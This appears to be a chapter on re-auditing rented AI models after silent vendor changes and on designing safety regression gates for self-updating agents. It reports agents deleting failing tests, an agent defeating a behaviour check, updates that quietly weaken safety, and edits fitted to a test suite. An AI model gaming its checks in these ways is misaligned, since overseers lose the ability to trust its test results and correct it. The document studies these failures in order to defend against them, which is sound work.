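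Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. With identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant after correction for multiple tests in the stricter analysis by founder name. Facchini also did not log which model version answered in 2025, and developed the study's theory after seeing these data.

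According to that theory, an audit result describes what an identifier returned on a certain date, and it expires when the vendor changes what the identifier returns. The vendor may replace the model. On October 8, 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash and announced this only in a changelog. The vendor may also keep the model but change how it runs. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Comparing hashes of the weights would not have revealed the change, although a new filter can change which requests get an answer. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises a similar problem with compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one customers receive.

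An expired result may still be correct. For five of the nine effects, Facchini's data rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations or more, but nobody could have known that without repeating the audit.

Repeat audits are necessary because vendors promise too little stability. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that their stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for one of the audited models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

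Facchini recommends that customers use a dated model version where possible and log which version answers each request. They should also save the exact prompts from the audit, so that a later difference in results can't come from a change in the test. A retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the reported version should trigger a new audit, even if none is scheduled.

The reported version may not reveal every change, though. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while its reported version stayed the same. With only two runs, Facchini couldn't tell whether the model had changed or whether its results normally vary that much. A company would need several runs close together to measure normal variation before it could interpret the difference.

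Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models, so that the result remains useful when one of them is replaced. This makes sense for the preference for elite universities, which appeared in all 16 model runs with the original pitch. It wouldn't work for version B of the email agent, because its refusal to email outsiders comes from fine-tuning one model. If the vendor retires that model, the company will have to fine-tune the replacement and test its refusals from scratch.

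## Safety regression suites as a gate on agents' updates

When a vendor changes a model, the company that rents it finds out afterward, if at all. An agent that edits its own instructions, skills, code or weights is easier to supervise in one respect, because the company can test each change before it takes effect. To do this, the company needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests rerun after every change, and a gate that accepts or rejects the change based on the results.

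Several research groups published gates for agents' updates in 2026. Some measure safety, but others protect only the agent's task performance. Even a good gate sometimes accepts a harmful update, and these errors add up when an agent updates itself hundreds of times.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose the email agent may propose edits to its own instructions. After a week of slow support tickets, it proposes a new line: "If a customer is waiting, reply to them directly." The edit then goes through four steps:

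1. The scaffold applies the edit to a copy of the agent while the current version keeps working.
2. A test program runs the suite on both versions under the same conditions.
3. The gate compares the results and applies an acceptance rule.
4. The scaffold installs the new version or discards it, and logs the edit, the results and the decision.

The steps are the same for a new skill (a saved procedure for one type of task) and for a round of fine-tuning.

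Even when the tests detect a safety failure, a gate that accepts any edit that raises the total score can let the edit through. Suppose the suite has 190 support tickets and 10 requests to email outsiders, which the agent should refuse. An edit that helps the agent solve 15 more tickets but makes it comply with all 10 requests will pass. The refusals therefore need a separate score and limit.

A gate with a bad rule may favor harmful updates, and Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure this. If an agent proposes two updates with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, the average rate is 20%. A gate that picks the second, perhaps because the updated agent closes more tickets, selects an update with a rate 10 points above that average. To calculate this difference, the company has to keep the rejected proposals and test them too.

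### What the suite contains and who may edit it

A suite for the email rule might contain these groups of tests.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | Send a contract to an outside lawyer |
| Permitted requests | Send the same contract to a colleague |
| Long sessions under pressure | Close a ticket, after a compaction, when only an email to the customer would close it |
| Attacks | Summarize a message that contains hidden instructions to reply to an outside address |
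| Past failures | Every request that ever got mail out |
| A check on the suite | Run everything on a copy of the agent without the email rule |

The permitted requests are necessary because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The last group shows whether the suite can fail an agent. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires this of its automatic checker. Developers have to supply deliberately broken models of the system, and a test fails if the checker accepts one of them. They also have to write the tests for a new capability before they build it, so that nobody can fit the tests to the system's observed behavior.

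The agent must not be able to edit the suite. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of code-repair agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, one agent improved its score by defeating a check on its behavior. According to Gong and colleagues, a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to change security tests or its own permissions. They also recommend that whoever proposes an update should not approve it. Using a second language model as the approver doesn't guarantee independence, because both models may have the same blind spots.

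A change to the gate needs more protection than a change to a skill. A bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a gate that skips its security tests affects every later update.

### Updates that lower safety without an attack

Agents can become less safe through ordinary updates, as the computer-operating agent SEAgent did in the earlier example. Some researchers call this misevolution.

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) followed 464 small programs that each steered an agent around a simulated grid, through ten rounds of self-updating. The gate checked only the task score and the number of steps. Without any attacker, the gate accepted at least one harmful update in 47.4% of the runs, and 30.4% of the runs became less safe at some point. Some recovered through later updates, so only 7.8% were still less safe at the end.

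In one of these grids, the agent has to reach its destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four possible updates earned the same task score in the same number of steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. The gate had no information that could separate those two from the safe ones. Researchers built these grids to expose such side effects, so 30.4% isn't an estimate for real agents.

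In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the lessons that agents write into memory after completing a task. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm in situations that only looked similar, and broad lessons did more harm than narrow ones. "Reply directly to customers who are waiting" could be a good lesson for the live chat it came from but later lead the agent to break the email rule.

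### Small errors over many updates

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of harmful updates. If an agent proposes 100 harmful updates and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or 99.4%. If only 10 of the agent's proposals are harmful, the chance is still 40%.

Tolerating a small loss in each update can allow a large loss over many updates. Test results vary by chance, so a company might accept any version whose refusal rate is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. Fifty updates that each lowered the refusal rate by half a point would all pass, and together they would lower it from 99% to 74%.

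The gate should therefore compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the last version that a person approved after thorough testing. With the same tolerance, it should reject any version below 98.5%, however small the latest drop was. Comparing with the previous version is still useful for finding which update caused a loss. If the company replaces the baseline too often, small losses can add up again. By the earlier sample-size formula, the suite needs about 6,100 tests per version to detect a drop from 99% to 98.5%.

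To limit the total risk of accepting a bad update, a company can set an error budget. It might allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a version that breaks the email rule 1% of the time or more. Each test then uses up part of the budget. Nobody knows in advance how many updates there will be, so the shares have to shrink. One simple schedule gives the k-th test a share of

α_k = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

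The first three shares are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. If the gate requires a perfect score, the number of tests is

n = ln(α_k) / ln(0.99)

rounded up. In the table, a "good agent" is one that breaks the rule once in 1,000 requests.

| Update | Share of the budget | Tests without a failure | Chance that a good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
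| 1st | 2.5% | 368 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 766 | 46% |
| 50th | 0.002% | 1,079 | 34% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 30% |

The hundredth update gets a share about 5,000 times smaller than the first one's, but needs only 3.3 times as many tests. False alarms are the bigger problem, since by the hundredth update the gate would reject a good agent 70% of the time. A gate that allows a few failures needs more tests but rejects fewer good updates.

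If the agent changes one word in a rejected edit and submits it again, that counts as a new test with a smaller share. Otherwise, the agent could keep resubmitting a harmful edit until it passed by luck.

### Telling an improvement from luck

Many self-improving agents accept any edit that raises the score on a small set of tasks, so they also accept some edits that were merely lucky. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replaced this rule with a statistical one for agents that edit a skill document. Their gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts wins (w), which only the new version solves, and losses (ℓ), which only the old version solves. It accepts an edit if all three of these conditions hold:

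w − λℓ > 0,  p < α,  ℓ / n ≤ τ

λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a loss. n is the number of tasks the old version solved, and τ caps the share of those that an edit may break. p is the probability of getting at least w wins by luck if the edit only broke even. With λ = 1, this is the probability that a fair coin would do as well. Eight wins and no losses give a p of 0.004, while five wins and three losses give 0.36. The usual gate would accept both edits, but SAGE would accept only the first at the customary 5% level.

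Compared with the usual gate, SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and matched it in the other. For DeepSeek-V4 on questions about office documents, the rate fell from 42.8% to 0%. A gate that rejected every update would also have a rate of 0%, but SAGE's final scores were on average 8.7 points higher than the usual gate's.

A "regression" in this study is a task that the agent used to solve and no longer does. The benchmarks cover mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents and simulated household tasks, so the results aren't evidence about safety.

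The same rule could let a safety failure through if a company mixed safety tests with ordinary tasks. Say the old version passes 180 tests, and an edit brings 20 wins and 4 losses. With λ = 1, p is 0.0008, and the edit breaks 2.2% of the tests that passed before. A gate with a 5% cap on broken tests would accept the edit, even if all four losses were tests of whether the agent refuses to email outsiders.

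Running SAGE on the safety tests alone wouldn't work either. An agent that already refuses nearly every request can't gain many wins, so the gate would reject almost every update. A safety gate must require good evidence that the new version is worse than the baseline by no more than a set margin. Finding no significant worsening isn't enough, because a small suite will usually miss a real one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test limits the error in a single comparison but not over a long series of edits. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, addresses this with a fixed error budget for the whole series. Each decision produces a certificate that records the verdict, the measurements and how much of the budget the test used.

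"Anytime-valid" means that a tester can check the results after every test and stop at any point without invalidating them. One such method works like a bet. To test whether the agent breaks the email rule at least 1% of the time, the tester starts with a balance of 1. She multiplies it by 0.995/0.99 (about 1.005) after each refusal and by 0.5 after each failure. If the failure rate is 1% or higher, the balance won't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore accept the agent once the balance reaches 20.

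The balance reaches 20 after 595 refusals without a failure, and each failure raises the number of refusals needed by about 138. A fixed test needs only 299 refusals but ends at the first failure. If the error budget shrinks with each update, the balance must reach 1/α_k instead of 20, where α_k is the error budget for update k.

Sengupta tested the combined system on 52 programming tasks. In single runs, it raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These are again task scores. Sengupta left the gate for scaffold edits out of the runs because it took too long, so the gate that would matter most for the email rule is untested in live use. Sengupta also leaves open whether the underlying guarantees hold when an agent generates the data it learns from.

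### Harm that the tests don't measure

Statistics can't fix a gate whose tests don't measure the harm, as with the sushi updates. Duan and colleagues built DoppelVet to catch such cases. It searches for an alternative update that earns the same scores as the proposed one but behaves visibly differently. It then runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the proposed update is less safe. It asks twice, reversing the order the second time, and averages the answers. If it finds no suitable alternative, or if the two answers disagree, it leaves the agent unchanged.

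In the grid experiment, DoppelVet reduced the share of runs that became less safe from 30.39% to 0.43%, or from 141 runs to 2. No run was still less safe at the end. The gate kept 89.6% of the safe updates.

The benefit was much smaller for a customer service agent that used tools. When DoppelVet chose which memories to keep, the agent broke policy in 34 of 176 new conversations (19.3%), compared with 40 (22.7%) for the ordinary check. In 24 cases, only one of two possible memories led to a violation. DoppelVet picked the safer memory in 16 of them, and random choice would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

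A better judge might achieve much of the same effect without the comparison. In the grids, Claude Opus 5 distinguished harmful from safe updates with an AUROC of 0.994 when it saw only the proposed update and 0.996 with the comparison. The comparison helped more in the customer service conversations, raising the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.937. Duan and colleagues add that preferring one update doesn't prove it is safe. If both memories lead the email agent to write to outsiders, DoppelVet may keep the one that does so less often.

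Tang and colleagues look for unmeasured harm by testing where a lesson shouldn't apply. Each lesson must specify when it applies, what it changes and what effect to expect. The gate then tests it on cases where it should help, similar-looking cases where it might do harm, and cases the agent already handles well. If failures are concentrated in one kind of situation, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again.

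With this gate, 3.6% of committed updates were harmful. If errors are independent, an agent that commits 50 updates at that rate has about an 84% chance of committing at least one harmful update.

### Limiting what the agent may propose

A gate has fewer kinds of unsafe update to catch if the agent can propose only certain kinds of change. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, the agent can change only policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions, and has no way to express a change to the tests. A program determines whether a proposal makes the policy stricter or looser. Stricter rules can take effect automatically once they pass the suite, while looser ones always need a person's approval. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect, and the system closes the proposal if the measured effect differs.

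This works because a program can easily tell which of two thresholds is stricter. It could work for an email rule in Cedar too, since a solver can compare two versions of the rule. It wouldn't work for an English instruction like "If a customer is waiting, reply to them directly". And if nobody reviews the proposals to loosen a rule, the agent can only become stricter and may eventually stop being useful.

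*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), from Intel, describes a set of filters and safety instructions around a chat model. A second model reads up to eight recent failures and proposes one change in English. Before any testing, a program rejects text that is longer than 500 characters or contains phrases such as "always comply". The gate then compares the new version with the previous one on test prompts. It accepts the change only if the rate of unsafe answers does not rise, the rate of refusals of harmless requests rises by no more than two points, and at least one of the two rates improves. If the gate rejects a change, the system restores the previous files byte for byte.

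In the first experiment, these checks stopped nine of eleven proposals. The text checks rejected five, four of them for weakening language, and the gate rejected four more, two of which would have increased unsafe answers.

Both accepted changes were meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. One told the model not to use general legal grounds to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms. Political misinformation wasn't on the list, and the instructions led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write false political posts that it otherwise refused. The gate missed the problem because its test prompts never exposed it.

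On separate test prompts, Haiku complied with 2.7% of harmful requests when it used the updated instructions and 0.0% without any of the added protection. Nobody had tested the updates on GPT-5.3-Codex beforehand, and it complied with 10.7% of harmful requests with the updated instructions and 1.3% without any added protection. Prompt injections succeeded less often against both models. The test had only 150 prompts, and none of the overall differences was statistically significant. Khan and colleagues responded by requiring later updates to pass the gate on each model separately.

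The gate also produced false alarms. It rejected one redesign because a single additional test prompt led to an unsafe answer, but GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe answers with that redesign on a fresh set of prompts. Khan and colleagues later adopted another version without running it through the gate. They had reviewed it themselves and could undo it with one command. But a company that allows such exceptions needs to log them as carefully as the gate's decisions.

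### Reusing the same tests

When a gate picks the best of several candidates, luck tends to make the winner look better than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 20 edits, none of which changes its true failure rate of 5%, and the gate tests each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one edit shows no more than one failure is about 53%. A company that installs such an edit and reports its score will believe the failure rate has fallen to 1% or less.

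If the requests stay the same, the agent may also pick up edits that fit those particular requests. One change Enmo Safety accepted began "For benchmark tool-use tasks". The model that wrote it had seen failures only on benchmarks, and the gate accepted the change because it helped on more benchmark tasks. In the email agent, a similar edit might be a rule to refuse mail to "example.com", because every outside address in the suite ends that way.

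The company should therefore keep some tests hidden from the agent. The agent can practice on one set, while the gate uses another and reports only whether the edit passed. After many attempts, the agent can still learn which kinds of edit pass. A third set, which neither the agent nor the gate uses, can show whether passing the gate still predicts safe behavior.

A test set can also stop being a fair test when people use its results to redesign a system. Khan and colleagues redesigned their system after reading its failures on the first test set, so they needed new prompts to evaluate the result. They had to draw fresh prompts two more times, and these still shared some attack templates with the earlier ones, so they weren't entirely new.

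If the company replaces part of the suite, a lower score may mean only that the new tests are harder. Gong and colleagues recommend running both the old and the new tests on the same saved versions of the agent, so the company can separate changes in the agent from changes in the suite. Tang and colleagues use fresh cases for their final decision whenever they have narrowed a lesson. The error-budget calculation above also requires fresh cases, because it assumes that each update is tested on a new random sample of requests.

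### Edits to text and edits to weights

For a text edit, the gate can combine tests with a diff. A reviewer who sees "reply to them directly" next to the ban on outside mail can reject the edit before running any tests. The tests are still necessary, because a harmless-looking rewording can make a model less likely to follow a rule. If the edit causes problems later, the company can find the line and remove it.

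A weight update has no readable diff, so the gate must rely on tests and internal measurements. It also needs a broader test suite, because training on one kind of example can change behavior elsewhere, as the experiments with insecure code showed. After training the email agent to close tickets, a company should test whether it still protects passwords, even though the training data contained nothing about them. Internal measurements can help identify updates that need more tests, but they're too unreliable to use for deciding whether to accept an update.

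Some agents change both text and weights. If the gate tests a new instruction only with the old weights, and new weights only with the old instruction, it never tests the version that the company will use. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem. At a minimum, the gate should run the full suite on the exact combination of files and weights before the company uses it.

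Restoring an old version is easy for both kinds of update if the company kept the files. But while the bad version was running, it may have written memories, created skills or generated training data for another model. Restoring one instruction file doesn't remove any of these. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair these leftover effects, or on whether the problem returns when the agent starts learning again. The log should therefore record which version wrote each memory and each training example, so that someone can find and recheck those from the bad version.

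### Guarantees that hold for any weights

For some rules, a company can prove that no weight update will break them. In *SEVerA*, a planning model writes an agent as a program, and every call to a language model has a contract:

for every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

Φ defines the valid inputs, f(x) is the output, and Ψ is the condition the output must satisfy. For the email agent, Ψ could require every recipient's address to be in the company's domain. The program checks each output against the contract. If the output fails, the program sends the model a description of the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If no attempt passes, it uses a fallback, such as saving the message as a draft.

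Before the agent runs, a verifier proves that the fallback satisfies the contract and that the whole program satisfies the user's specification. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, because the program never releases an output that fails the check. Further fine-tuning can't make the program violate the contract, though it can change how well the model does its job.

Banerjee and colleagues report no violations across four kinds of task. They cite an earlier finding that unrestricted customer service agents broke policy in 68% to 76% of interactions. Their agent, running on a small 8-billion-parameter model, completed 52.6% of the tasks in an airline customer service benchmark. On a program verification benchmark it succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best rival, so the restrictions didn't reduce performance there.

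The proof holds only if the user's checkers and the stated facts about them are correct. If a faulty checker accepts any address with the company's name anywhere in it, an outsider could register a domain containing that name, and the verified agent would send mail there. The contract also covers only outputs that a program can check, which leaves out the ban on embarrassing customers. And if the agent can edit the specification, a new proof will show only that the agent complies with the edited version.

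The contract doesn't preserve the model's own tendency to refuse, either. After a weight update, the model might try to email outsiders in one task in ten instead of one in 1,000, and the checker would still stop every message. The company should count how often the checker rejects an output, because a sharp rise would suggest that the update has also made the model less likely to follow rules that no checker enforces.
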